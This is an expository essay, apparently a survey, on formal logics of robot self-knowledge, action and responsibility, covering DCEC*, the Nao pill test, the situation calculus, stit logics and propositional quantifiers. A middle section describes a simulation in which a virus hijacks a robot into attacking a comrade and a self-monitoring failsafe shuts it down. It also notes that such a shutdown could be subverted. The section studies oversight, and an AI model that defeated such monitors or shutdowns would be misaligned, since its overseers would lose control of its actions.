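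### A theorem about "I"

The gap matters because, in the same paper, Bringsjord and colleagues claim as a theorem of DCEC* that if an agent has a first-person belief that it has some attribute, one cannot prove any formula that ascribes this attribute to any term. They count this among the requirements that philosophers such as Perry have set for a theory of "I".

As stated, the theorem is hardly specific to the first person. A belief may be false, so we can't prove that robot 8 is leaking from robot 7's belief that it is. The theorem can also hold only for belief, whereas the pill test uses knowledge. By R4, K(I, t4, Spoke(I*)) implies Spoke(I*), which does ascribe speech to a term.

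A more interesting version would be that a first-person belief alone never gives the agent the corresponding belief about a *named* individual. This is true of the robot with the wiped serial number, and a logic for robots ought to respect it. But it also prevents the step from "I spoke" to "R3 spoke", so the two parts of the paper are compatible only with the extra premise that each robot knows its own name. This is a harmless assumption for a working Nao, and an engineer could add it in one line.

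With the premise in place, though, a robot can pass the pill test without representing the first person. A robot that stored "R3 spoke" and never used the star would give the same answer. A test of the star would start by erasing the robot's record of its name. The robot should then prove that it didn't take the pill when asked "Did you take a dumbing pill?", but still say that it doesn't know when asked "Did R3 take a dumbing pill?"

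### What the tests say about self-consciousness

Newspapers reported the Nao demonstration under headlines such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*. The logician Jan Broersen called such reports a gross exaggeration in *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?*, a post on the blog of his research project, REINS. The robots solve a well-known kind of puzzle, for which they need a few simple patterns of reasoning and a memory of what they said before.

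Broersen grants that observing oneself is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but remembering one's own words seems to him the wrong sort of self-observation. Even a robot that could observe and evaluate its own reasoning would meet a necessary but not sufficient condition for self-consciousness.

There is little disagreement about the facts. In its own account of the demonstration, the RAIR Lab calls the process "relatively simple" reasoning. Bringsjord states at the start of the paper that he doesn't believe any of these robots is self-conscious, and he holds that no mere machine can have the kind of consciousness that true self-consciousness requires (he adds that some of his co-authors may disagree). The aim is to build machines that pass well-defined tests, an approach he calls Psychometric AI, and to capture only the logical structure of self-consciousness.

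Broersen's objection therefore refutes the headlines but doesn't undermine the paper's official aim. The paper is weaker on the distinctive structure of self-consciousness. If that structure is the difference between "I" and a name, the pill test as run doesn't depend on it, though the mirror test at least has an axiom that does.

### Is DCEC* the only logic of its kind?

The claim that DCEC* is unique comes from the 2014 paper on akratic robots, part of which Bringsjord and Giancola's slides reproduce. That paper says DCEC* has facilities for modalities and self-referential statements "that no other computational logic enjoys". The paper on the pill test claims more cautiously that, as far as its authors know, only the DCEC* family can prove the philosophers' requirements for "I" as theorems.

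"Self-referential" here means first-person attitudes. Bello and colleagues treat "self-reference/de se attitudes" as a single feature, and the calculus's core grammar has no names for its own sentences. The obvious alternatives are therefore indexical logics, some of which are much older than the calculus.

| | Core DCEC* | Lesperance and Levesque (1990) | Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
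| "I" | the term a*, which occurs in two rules | the term "self", which refers to the agent of the index | no term, since every sentence is about the agent |
| "Now" | an ordinary name for a moment | refers to the time of the index | none |
| A robot that fails to recognise itself on a monitor | expressible | expressible | not expressible |
| Obligation, intention and speech | an operator for each | none | none |

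Lesperance and Levesque's logic is 24 years older than the claim and has a term for "now", which DCEC* lacks. A logic needs that term to represent what Perry's professor believes, just as it needs "I" to represent what the shopper believes.

Their logic even meets the more interesting version of the requirement about "I". Suppose that robot a has just spoken and robot b was silent. The speaker has lost the record of its name, so it can't rule out that it is b, and that b spoke while a was silent. "I spoke" is true in both cases, so the speaker knows it. "Robot a spoke" is false in one case and "robot b spoke" in the other, so it knows neither. This small model is a counterexample to the step from "I" to a name, so the step is invalid. Bringsjord and colleagues reject such models as an account of meaning, so to show that DCEC* never allows the step, they would have to show that no proof ends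 in it. The paper on the pill test doesn't show this.

DCEC* comes with working provers, which supports the claim if one stresses the word "computational", but they cover only parts of the calculus. The prover used in the pill test had no perception operator, and the fragment for which Govindarajulu and colleagues described a proof algorithm in 2019 has no first-person terms. They left proving the algorithm sound and complete to future work.

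The combination does seem unusual. A rule like the exception for self-sacrifice needs knowledge, intention, obligation, time and a first person together, and neither of the rivals in the table has all of these. So the claim is wrong about first-person attitudes alone, but plausible about the number of operators DCEC* combines with them.

### Extensions, and a robot that talks to itself

Most later work by the same group broadened the calculus but did little more with the star. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, added sentences about what would have happened if things had been different, which moral reasoning often needs. *Strength Factors* (2017) added degrees of certainty to beliefs. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) presents the calculus as one member of a family and notes that another theory of change,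 such as the situation calculus, could replace the event calculus inside it.

*Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017) uses the calculus to track what people in a smart room know and believe. The room uses none of the duty operators and doesn't need to be self-conscious. Judging by the mirror and pill tests, the paper overstates the case when it says earlier work had "significantly mechanized" self-consciousness. The RAIR Lab (2022) also lists work by Giancola and Bringsjord on turning modal proofs into plain-language explanations.

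Vacura (2020), in *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context*, drew on the calculus to develop a "deontic cognitive event ontology", a formal vocabulary that links this kind of reasoning to Semantic Web standards.

The extension that bears most directly on self-knowledge comes from Palermo. Pipitone and Chella (2019), in *A Calculus for Robot Inner Speech and Self-Awareness*, start from psychological theories on which talking to oneself helps to produce self-awareness. They allow speaker and hearer to be the same agent, so S(a, a, t, p) means that a robot rehearses p to itself. They also divide knowledge into three kinds: general knowledge of a domain, knowledge of the present surroundings, and self-knowledge, which covers facts about the robot's inner state. Three of their rules then work as a chain:

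- A robot that perceives p produces a message about p.
- A robot that produces a message about p rehearses it to itself.
- A robot that has self-knowledge of p has self-knowledge that it has this knowledge.

The third rule is axiom 4 for self-knowledge, which the core of DCEC* lacks. In the example given for it, a robot is moving an object when it sees itself in a mirror. It turns its attention to itself and in effect asks, "What am I doing?" This inner speech makes it aware of itself, the object and the grasping. It then knows that it is grasping the object, and knows that it knows this. Before the inner speech, it made the same movements without any of this knowledge.

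The calculus shows how such knowledge could spread once it exists, but the example takes self-recognition as given, since its first premise is that robot a perceives *robot a* grasping the object. Cogito, by contrast, had to wave at the mirror to find out which robot it was seeing. Pipitone and Chella's grammar also has no star, so "self-knowledge" is knowledge that a has about a. By the standard of the robot at the security monitor, the term describes what the knowledge is about and leaves out the first person. Pipitone and Chella call their work preliminary and leave open how the robot's questions arise and how it finds the answers.

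*Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Typed Intensional FOL* (July 2026) proposes robots with an explicit symbol for the self, using a logic other than DCEC*. When one robot's gripper fails to lift a heavy object, the robot forms a sentence saying that it knows it can't lift the object while running its grasping routine. The paper names modal logics for agents as the closest ancestors of its design. The gripper example combines the robot's knowledge of its own knowledge, ability and current action, but the core rules of DCEC* have no operator for ability.

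## Knowing what one is doing and can do

Ben means to call his mother, then remembers that he needs to call his sister. He picks up the phone to dial his sister's number and calls his mother by mistake. Bello and colleagues borrow the case from Knobe and Malle, who study how people judge whether an act is intentional. It separates four things:

- Ben does not know which act he has done. Until his mother answers, he believes that he has called his sister.
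- He does not call his mother knowingly, because he would have to know while dialling that the call will reach her.
- He does not intend to call her at that moment, although he did a minute earlier.
- He knows how to call his sister, because he knows her number and can dial it. He just fails to do it this time.

Knowing which act one has done is also not enough for doing something knowingly. If a robot knows that it has pressed the left of two buttons but doesn't know that this button starts the fire alarm, it hasn't started the alarm knowingly.

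### Opening a safe

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observed that most research on planning assumed an agent that knows everything relevant to its task. Before adopting a plan, an agent without all this knowledge must check whether the plan is physically possible and whether it has the information to carry it out. These information requirements are called knowledge preconditions.

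Suppose a robot with a working arm stands in front of a locked safe. It knows that dialling the combination will open the safe, but it can't do this unless it knows which number the combination is. Two formulas express the difference:

- K ∃x (x is the combination): the robot knows that the safe has a combination.
- ∃x K (x is the combination): there is a number that the robot knows to be the combination.

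This is the contrast between *de dicto* and *de re* again, applied to numbers. Moore defines "can" *de re*. An agent can bring about p if there is some action that the agent knows will result in p. "Dial the combination" doesn't qualify until the robot can replace "the combination" with digits.

### A robot that always knows what it has done

Moore's theory uses the situation calculus, a logic of action in which each situation is the result of a sequence of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Moore treated situations as possible worlds. Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque later added an axiom for how a robot's actions change the set of situations it can't rule out.

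Delgrande and Levesque (2012), in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, give a variant of it. Each action comes with a sensor reading, positive or negative. If W(s) is the set of situations that the robot can't rule out in s, the axiom amounts to this:

W(do(a, s)) = {do(a, u) : u is in W(s), and the sensor for a gives the same reading in u as in s}

The axiom determines which situations the robot can't rule out after it does an action a. These are the results of doing a in each situation it couldn't rule out before, except those in which the sensor would have given a different reading. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a lid is shut. If it rolls forward, both possibilities remain. If it then looks at the lid and the lid is shut, it rules out the situation in which the lid is open.

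The axiom has the same action a on both sides, so after the robot presses the left button, every situation it can't rule out ends with that press. The robot therefore knows, without needing evidence, that it pressed the left button. The same holds for each earlier step, so the robot also remembers everything it has done. In the pill test, a robot that reasoned with this axiom would know, without listening for its own voice, that it had spoken.

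This infallibility can be useful. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque 1999; first version 1995) describes a robot that reads the combination of a safe from a piece of paper. The robot decides whether to look, but not which number it sees, and the action read(z) is possible only if z is the combination. After doing read(351724), for example, the robot knows that it did so, and therefore knows that 351724 is the number to dial.

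### Noisy acts

Wheels slip, so a robot that tries to move 3 metres may move 3.2. Under Scherl and Levesque's axiom, it would know the exact distance. Bacchus and colleagues instead write the action as advance(x, y), where x is the distance the robot tries to move and y the distance it actually moves. The robot controls only x. They add a predicate for pairs of actions that the robot can't tell apart, such as advance(3.0, 3.2) and advance(3.0, 2.8), because in both it tries to move 3 metres. Under the revised axiom, the situations that remain possible are those that result from any action the robot can't distinguish from the one that happened.

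Suppose the error is at most 0.2 metres per move, and the robot starts from a known position. After one attempt to move 3 metres, it knows that it is between 2.8 and 3.2 metres from the start. After a second attempt, it knows that it is between 5.6 and 6.4 metres away. If a position sensor with the same margin of error now reads 6.3, the true distance is between 6.1 and 6.5, and the robot can combine the two ranges to get 6.1 to 6.4. It now knows from the sensor, not from having acted, that it has moved further than it tried to.

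A robot that tracks only the range of possible values loses information. If its sensor can be wrong by up to 2 units, even a long series of readings between 2.8 and 3.1 can't narrow the range further than 1.1 to 4.8. So Bacchus and colleagues also give each possible situation a weight, and after every action they multiply it by the likelihood of that version of the action. The likelihood can depend on circumstances, such as whether the floor is slippery.

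They use the example of a book in a room that may be dark to show that a robot must sometimes take its own act of observing into account. The light is on or off and the book is present or absent, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot can see the book only if the light is on. It looks and sees the book. If it updated only on "there is a book", the probability that the light is on would stay at one half, but updating on "I saw a book" raises it to 1.

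Vaishak Belle and Levesque extended this approach from discrete to continuous quantities and built a working system on it, which *PREGO* describes. The robot is uncertain about distances, but it always knows what it tried to do, and it always considers the action that really happened possible. It may not know what it has done, but unlike Ben, it can't be certain of something false about it.

### Mistaken acts

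Delgrande and Levesque start from a case like Ben's. Three switches are off. In bad light, an agent tries to flip the centre switch but flips the left one. It now believes that the left switch is off. If it had meant to flip the left switch, the same physical event would have led it to believe that the switch was on. The events alone therefore don't determine what the agent believes, so Delgrande and Levesque also record the actions it believes it is performing.

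A designer specifies which mistakes are possible. For example, a robot presses the button it means to press when the light is on, but may hit a neighbouring button when the light is off. Each situation also has a rank. The robot believes whatever is true in all situations of rank 0, and keeps the others so that it can revise its beliefs if they turn out to be wrong.

In another of their examples, an agent tries to paint an object red, but the attempt fails and nothing happens. The agent doesn't know whether the object was already red.

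| What may have happened | Red now? | Rank after the attempt | Rank after seeing that it is not red |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was not red, and the agent painted it. | yes | 0 | 2 |
| It was red, and the agent painted it. | yes | 0 | 2 |
| It was not red, and the painting failed. | no | 1 | 0 |
| It was red, and the painting failed. | yes | 1 | 3 |

In this theory, an agent can be wrong about its own action and later discover the mistake. For example, after trying to paint an object red, the agent believes that it has done so. Once it sees that the object is not red, it believes that the painting failed.

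By default, the latest information takes priority. If somebody tells the agent that the object is red after all, the two situations in which the painting succeeded return to rank 0, and the agent again believes that it painted the object. Delgrande and Levesque explain how to give sensing priority over hearsay, which would prevent this.

Relying on a list of possible mistakes is harder to avoid. Suppose a robot means to do one thing and does another that isn't on the list. Then no situation fits both what happened and what the robot thinks it did. The robot believes whatever is true in all situations of rank 0, and since there are none, it believes everything.

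Later papers in this line also distinguish the act an agent intends from the act that occurs. Delgrande and Levesque, in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, treat the world as deterministic, so even a coin flip is uncertain only because the agent doesn't know enough about the world. Claßen and Delgrande (2021), in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, build the distinction into the actions themselves and also apply it to unreliable sensors.

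### The hijacked robot

An attacker can make a robot do something that no designer listed. In a simulation by Bello and colleagues, a robot is obliged to help injured comrades. When it finds one, it can either hand over a medical kit or push the person off a ledge into a lava pit. Whenever the robot intends to help, a virus takes over its motor system and makes it attack the person instead.

| Run | Virus | Self-monitoring | What happens |
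|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | no | The robot attacks, and its reasoning ends in a contradiction. |
| 2 | active | yes | The robot detects that the act is not its own and shuts itself down. |
| 3 | absent | yes | The robot helps and classifies the act as its own. |

The contradiction in run 1 depends on a rule that an agent intended an act if it is seen doing it and is known to have foreseen the result. The robot sees itself attack and knows that attacks injure people, so it concludes that it intended to attack. It also intended to help, but the two intentions contradict each other only if we add the premise that nobody intends to help and attack the same person at once.

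To remove the contradiction, Bello and colleagues draw on the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that an agent doesn't own an act that it can neither monitor nor veto. One of Levy's cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove across town and made a fatal attack on his in-laws, apparently while asleep. The robot owns an outcome, meaning that the outcome results from its own intention, if it formed a first-person intention to do the act, perceives itself doing it, and knows of no other event that would have produced the outcome. A monitoring rule checks each act against these conditions, and a failsafe turns the robot off when an act has no matching intention.

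The constraint can't remove the contradiction by itself, because adding a premise in a logic of this kind never cancels an earlier conclusion. The veto has to remove it by stopping the robot before the attack. This works only if the virus doesn't interfere with the shutdown command, but shutting down is one of the robot's actions, and the virus has taken over the machinery that produces them.

Bello and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to meet these requirements without a formalism as expressive as DCEC\*. The simulation is weak evidence for this claim. The robot detects the virus by comparing what it intended with what it sees itself do, much as the robot that listens for its own voice compares a command with a sound. A monitoring program that refers to the machine as "robot 7" could make the same comparison. It would need a first-person term only if it could lose track of which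 robot it was monitoring.

### Whatever a robot intends, it does

Scherl and Levesque's axiom lets a robot know whatever it does. The core rules of DCEC\* more strangely imply that a robot does whatever it intends. By R13, a robot that intends to act perceives itself acting. By R1, it knows what it perceives, and by R4, what it knows is true. For example, if robot r intends at noon to help somebody at one o'clock, the rules imply that r does help.

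1. I(r, noon, r\* helps at one). This is the premise.
2. P(r, noon, r\* helps at noon). This follows by R13.
3. K(r, noon, r\* helps at noon). This follows by R1.
4. r\* helps at noon. This follows by R4.

The act comes an hour early because R13, as Bello and colleagues print it, gives the perceived act the time of the intention. That may be a typesetting error, but correcting it wouldn't solve the problem. The robot would then perceive at noon that it helps at one, and by R1 and R4 it would be certain to help at one.

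The hijacked robot intends to help and does not help. If we add the fact that it doesn't help to these rules, we get a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction proves everything. The same happens with a robot whose wheel jams as it sets off. So the core calculus can't consistently describe a robot that tries to do something and fails. (If we also treat r and r\* as the same agent, the rule that leads from duties to intentions ensures that a robot carries out every real duty it recognises. There could then be no akratic robots.)

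Alongside the core rules, Bello and colleagues use a better one, under which an agent does an act it intends if its motor system is not busy with a different act. In run 1, the virus keeps the motor system busy with the attack, so the robot doesn't act on its intention to help. With this rule, R13 is not needed to get from intention to action, and the hijacking story is consistent only without R13. A milder repair would be to let the intention lead to a *belief* that one is acting. R4 doesn't apply to beliefs, so the robot could then be wrong, like the agent with the paint.

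### Grades of guilt

The rule for ascribing intentions in the hijacking example treats doing something knowingly as doing it intentionally. Criminal law distinguishes the two, and Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of `Mens Rea'*, formalises several of its distinctions. ("Mens rea" means "guilty mind".) The table lists the American categories he uses, in decreasing order of culpability, and applies them to an example in which a robot releases a gas that makes a worker ill.

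| Category | The robot's state of mind | An excuse that would still work against a ban on such acts |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | Making the worker ill was its aim. | "I did not mean to." |
| Knowing | It was certain that the worker would fall ill. | "I did not know that this would happen." |
| Reckless | It was aware of the risk and went ahead. | "I did not know that there was a risk." |
| Negligent | It was unaware, but a reasonable agent would have known. | "No reasonable agent would have known." |
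| Strict liability | irrelevant | none about its state of mind |

Broersen leaves out the purposeful category because his logic has no operator for goals or intentions. It is a stit ("sees to it that") logic. In these logics time branches, so several histories (complete courses of events) are possible at each moment, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. The agent sees to it that p if p is true in every history its choice leaves open. In most such logics the effect is immediate, but Broersen places it in the next state, partly because computer scientists do so and partly because the usual logics for several agents are undecidable.

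[r stit]p means that robot r sees to it that p, and K[r stit]p means that r does so knowingly. Strict liability requires only [r stit](the worker is ill), while the knowing category requires K[r stit](the worker is ill).

Knowledge is not enough for guilt either. Broersen imagines a man thrown off a high building who survives because he lands on somebody, who dies. The falling man knows that he is about to hit a person, but he hasn't committed a criminal act. By one of Broersen's axioms, however, every agent sees to whatever is already unavoidable, so the formula for knowingly doing harm is true of the falling man. To exclude him, the formula must also require that the result was still avoidable.

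Under these formulas, the hijacked robot's responsibility depends on how the virus works. If the virus is a part of the machine that always turns help into an attack, then by choosing to help, the robot unknowingly sees to it that its comrade is injured. It has an excuse under every category except strict liability and perhaps negligence, if it should have scanned for viruses. But if a hacker is deciding at that moment whether to activate the virus, the robot's choice leaves open a history in which the comrade is unharmed, so the robot sees to the injury only together with the hacker.

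Recent work adds intentions. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* uses three categories of responsibility that it credits to Broersen. Roughly, responsibility is causal if the agent brought something about, informational if it did so knowingly, and motivational if it did so intentionally. In the version with the built-in virus, the robot has only causal responsibility. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) combines agency with knowledge, belief, obligation and intention, and *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramirez Abarca, 2023) proves soundness and completeness results for logics of this kind.

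This weakens the case that DCEC\* is unique, which rested on how many operators it combines. The 2022 logic has most of the same operators, although its list includes neither speech nor a first-person term, and it appeared eight years after the claim was made.

### Two buttons

A robot stands at a locked door with two buttons. One opens the door and the other does nothing, but the robot doesn't know which is which. It can't tell these two cases apart:

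| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | The door opens. | The door stays shut. |
| Press the right button | The door stays shut. | The door opens. |

In both cases there is a button that opens the door, so the robot knows that some one-press plan works. But it doesn't know which button opens the door, so there is no particular one-press plan that it knows will work. The robot is able to open the door but doesn't know how. *Doing Without Action Types* describes an agent in this position as having the causal ability to open the door but not the epistemic ability.

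Stit logic cannot easily express this difference. The formula K◇[r stit]open, where ◇ means "it is possible that", is true in the example because in each case the robot has a choice that opens the door. Knowing how to open it would require the same choice to work in both cases. But a choice in stit logic is only a set of histories, and the two cases have different histories, so the model does not represent pressing the left button in case 1 and pressing it in case 2 as the same act.

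In 2017, John Horty and Eric Pacuit therefore added action types, which are labels such as "press left" that apply to choices in different cases. A robot knows how to open the door if some label available to it stands for a choice that opens the door in every case it can't rule out. The designer has to exclude labels such as "press the button that works", which would stand for a successful choice in both cases and so wrongly imply that the robot knows how to open the door. "Dial the combination" fails as an instruction for opening the safe for the same reason.

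*Doing Without Action Types* presents a stit logic that gives the same results without labels. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, by Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, also avoids labels, and applies its logic to puzzles about what an agent ought to do when it lacks information. For example, an agent has to bet on a coin it can't see. In one sense it ought to bet on the side facing up, but in another it has no such duty, because it can't knowingly do so.

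A logic can do without labels by letting the robot's uncertainty relate whole histories. The robot can't tell a history in which it presses left in case 1 from one in which it presses left in case 2, but it can tell both from any history in which it presses right. It knows how to open the door if it has a choice under which the door opens in all the histories that it can't tell apart. This brings back the assumption that the robot always knows which button it is pressing.

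The robot's knowledge also changes as it acts. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) distinguishes knowing how from three kinds of knowledge that game theorists call *ex ante*, *ex interim* and *ex post*. Before it chooses (*ex ante*), the robot knows only that one of the buttons works. While it presses the left button (*ex interim*), it knows which button it is pressing but not whether the door will open. Afterwards (*ex post*), it can see whether the door opened.

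That last piece of knowledge lets the robot make a longer plan, which is to press left and then, if the door stays shut, press right. The robot knows that this plan opens the door in both cases, so it does know how to open the door if it has time for two presses. In Moore's theory, an agent can carry out an instruction like "if p, do this, otherwise do that" only if it knows at that point whether p is true, so the robot must be able to see the door. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues worked out an account of knowing how in the situation calculus with knowledge.

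The plan also requires the robot to press the buttons it means to press. In the dark, it may hit the neighbouring button by mistake, so it could press the useless button twice and conclude that neither works.

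## Speaking of all one's beliefs at once

Suppose a hospital robot stores thousands of sentences about doors, lifts and patients, and engineers have found a few errors every time they checked its knowledge base against the building. The robot can't tell which sentences are currently wrong, or it would delete them. But it has good reason to accept "Some of my beliefs are false" and to look again before it moves a patient. It may also have reason to accept "There is something relevant that I have not thought of" and to ask a nurse.

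Neither sentence is about a particular belief. The operator B is enough to say that the robot believes lift 4 is working when it is not. We can join several such formulas with "or", but the result covers only the beliefs we have listed. First-order modal logic adds the quantifier ∃x, whose variable stands for an individual. The formula ∃x(B(x is working) ∧ ¬(x is working)) means that the robot wrongly believes of some machine that it is working, so it would be false if the robot's only error concerned a patient's name. Leaving out "is working" gives Bx, which is not well formed, because B must apply to a formula and x stands for an individual, such as a lift.

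A propositional quantifier has a variable p that stands for a proposition, so p can take the place of a whole sentence. "Some of my beliefs are false" becomes:

∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p)

The position of the quantifier matters, as it did for *de dicto* and *de re* belief. B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p) means that the robot believes at least one of its beliefs is false. ∃pB(Bp ∧ ¬p) means that there is a particular proposition that the robot believes to be a false belief of its own.

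Such quantifiers need a rule for moving from "all" to an instance. Kit Fine gave them strong axioms in 1970. As Fan (2026) explains in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, if something holds for every p, Fine's axioms let us replace p with any formula, even one that contains quantifiers. Fan's system lets us replace p only with another variable. Several paradoxes depend on which rule is used.

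### A proposition as a set of worlds

*Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory* (Benzmüller and Paulson, 2009) translates these quantifiers into ordinary higher-order logic, so logicians can use the good theorem provers that already exist for it instead of writing a new one. A proposition becomes the set of worlds in which it is true. A modal operator becomes a function that takes one set of worlds and returns another. The function for B takes a set p and returns the set of worlds w such that p contains every world the robot considers possible in w.

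The formula B∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p) means "The robot believes that some of its beliefs are false". R(w, v) means "in world w, the robot considers world v possible".

1. Bp is true in w if p contains every v with R(w, v).
2. ¬p is true in w if p does not contain w.
3. So ∃p(Bp ∧ ¬p) is true in w if some set p contains every v with R(w, v) but does not contain w.
4. The whole sentence is true in w if, for every u with R(w, u), some set p contains every v with R(u, v) but does not contain u.

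The result contains no modal operators, only worlds, sets and the relation R.

If R(w, w) holds, every set that contains all the worlds the robot considers possible in w also contains w, so no set meets the condition in step 3. If R(w, w) does not hold, the set of worlds the robot considers possible in w meets it. "Some of my beliefs are false" therefore means that the robot has ruled out the actual world. The sentence in step 4 means that in every world the robot considers possible, it has ruled out that world.

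Under axioms D, 4 and 5, the usual axioms for belief, no robot can believe that some of its beliefs are false, even if many of its past beliefs were false. As a condition on worlds, axiom 5 requires that if u and v are both possible from w, then v is possible from u. If u and v are the same world, this means that every world the robot considers possible is possible from itself. Step 4 then fails unless the robot considers no world possible, which axiom D forbids.

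Philosophers call a similar problem the preface paradox. An author believes every sentence of a book but writes in the preface that some of them are surely wrong. In possible-worlds semantics, an agent that believes each of many propositions also believes their conjunction, so the preface contradicts the book. A designer who wants a robot that can believe some of its own beliefs are wrong must either drop axiom 5 for belief or give up possible-worlds semantics.

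Benzmüller and Paulson prove that a sentence is valid in their modal logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. For each formula, the quantifier's range must include the set of worlds where that formula is true, but it need not include every set of worlds. They tried existing provers on small problems, such as the claim that in every accessible world some proposition p is true, which follows if we choose the set of all worlds for p. The slowest prover took one second.

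The provers can also prove facts about the logics themselves. One test problem was to prove that a general pattern of axioms corresponds to a general condition on worlds, and the slowest prover took 3.7 seconds. Axioms T, D, 4 and 5 are special cases of this pattern. Benzmüller and Paulson call their experiments simple and leave open how well the method works on harder problems.

Their paper appeared five years before the claim that DCEC\* is unique. It already offered any number of modal operators, working provers, and quantifiers over propositions, which the calculus still lacked in 2017.

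### LogiKEy and Gewirth's argument

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) turns this method into a framework called LogiKEy, which has three layers. The first contains logics and combinations of logics, the second contains ethical or legal theories written in them, and the third contains applications. In the kind of robot the paper describes, a planner proposes actions and a separate ethical reasoner checks them against the theories before the robot carries them out.

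If a theory needs a different logic of obligation, the designer changes some definitions in the first layer and keeps the same provers. This is useful because simple logics of obligation have trouble representing duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. For example, a robot ought not to spill the soup, but if it does, it ought to mop the floor. One of LogiKEy's two larger case studies covers such duties under the European Union's data protection law.

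The other is an ethical theory, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's "principle of generic consistency". Its main steps are:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods, at least for me.
5. I therefore have a claim right to them.
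6. Every agent that acts for purposes therefore has a claim right to its freedom and well-being.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) encodes Gewirth's argument in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs. The encoding needs operators for necessity and conditional obligation. It also needs quantifiers that range over more than individuals, because "any purpose whatsoever" covers everything an agent might aim at. Finally, it needs a way to express "I", since Gewirth argues from the agent's own point of view.

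The treatment of "I" follows a theory by the philosopher David Kaplan. A context is a pair of an agent and a world, and the meaning of a sentence is a function from contexts to sets of worlds. In a context whose agent is robot 7, "I am leaking" yields the set of worlds in which robot 7 is leaking. A sentence is valid in Kaplan's sense if it is true in every context at that context's own world. "I am speaking" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have kept quiet. A valid sentence about "I" therefore holds for every agent of a context, which fits Gewirth's claim that the last step, from "I" to every agent, is purely logical.

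Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that they found and repaired some minor problems in Gewirth's argument, and that the repaired version is valid. That is an achievement for an argument philosophers have disputed for decades, but a proof checker only establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises. One can still deny that needing something gives anyone a right to it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend the theory.

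András Kornai has proposed using Gewirth's principle to constrain artificial general intelligence. A machine that recognises itself and humans as agents with purposes would have to accept that humans have these rights, or else contradict itself. The encoding is a first step towards assessing his proposal. A machine that accepts the conclusion might still not act on it, as the akratic robot shows.

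The encoding's ordinary necessity operators vary the world but keep the context fixed. A belief operator built the same way would share the limitation of the egocentric logics, which can't describe a robot that fails to recognise itself on a monitor. But higher-order logic can also quantify over contexts, so a designer could define a belief operator that changes the agent along with the world, as Lesperance and Levesque do.

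### What a robot believes at noon

The first paradox, which Arthur Prior proved in 1961, requires only one agent. Suppose that a robot believes at noon that everything it believes at noon is false. Let Np mean "the robot believes p at noon", and let s be the proposition ∀p(Np → ¬p). Our assumption is then Ns.

1. Suppose that s is true.
2. Then everything the robot believes at noon is false. This applies to s as well: Ns → ¬s.
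3. Since the robot believes s at noon, s is false. This contradicts line 1, so s is false.
4. If s is false, not everything the robot believes at noon is false. There is some q that the robot believes at noon and that is true.
5. Since q is true and s is false, q is not s.

So the robot has at least two beliefs at noon, one false and one true. This is no surprise in possible-worlds semantics, where an agent already believes every logical truth. But the proof assumes nothing about belief, so N could equally mean "the robot displays at noon that". Suppose an engineer clears a robot's screen and makes it display, at noon, only the sentence "Everything I display at noon is false." By Prior's theorem, either the robot also displays something true, or it has failed to display the proposition s. There is only one sentence on the screen, so in this logic we have to say that the sentence, though grammatical,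 doesn't express what it seems to express.

One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting line 2, where s replaces the variable p in s itself. Fine's rule permits this substitution, but Fan's does not. Halpern and Rêgo's logic in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* allows only formulas without quantifiers to replace the variable, and s contains a quantifier. With that restriction, "everything" in the displayed sentence means "everything that can be said without quantifiers". The sentence is then no longer about itself, and it is true if the robot displays nothing else. The disadvantage is that "all my beliefs" no longer includes the robot's beliefs about all its beliefs.

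### Two robots that check each other

Hospitals could try to guard against errors by acting only on what two robots both believe. Suppose that this works perfectly, so that whatever robots 7 and 8 both believe is true. It seems that each could still have false beliefs, provided they never made the same mistake. According to Fan, the philosopher Lloyd Humberstone showed that this is impossible:

- Suppose that robot 7 falsely believes p and robot 8 falsely believes q.
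- "p or q" follows from p, so robot 7 believes it. It also follows from q, so robot 8 believes it.
- Both robots therefore believe "p or q", which is false.

So if two robots never share a false belief, one of them has no false beliefs. Similarly, if every truth is known to at least one of the two robots, then one of them knows every truth. Otherwise, there would be a truth p that robot 7 doesn't know and a truth q that robot 8 doesn't know, so neither would know the truth "p and q".

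Fan blocks both arguments by letting the quantifier range over a limited collection of propositions, which may contain p and q without containing "p or q" or "p and q". His reason is that propositions are things an agent can grasp, and an agent may grasp two propositions without grasping a combination of them. That is hard to believe of a robot with a theorem prover, which can derive "p or q" from p in one step.

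The restriction makes better sense as a description of what the hospital compares. If the robots exchange only reports of the form "door n is open", no report has the form "p or q". Robot 7 can then be wrong about door 3 and robot 8 about door 5 without sharing a false report. This protects the hospital, but only for the kinds of report on the list.

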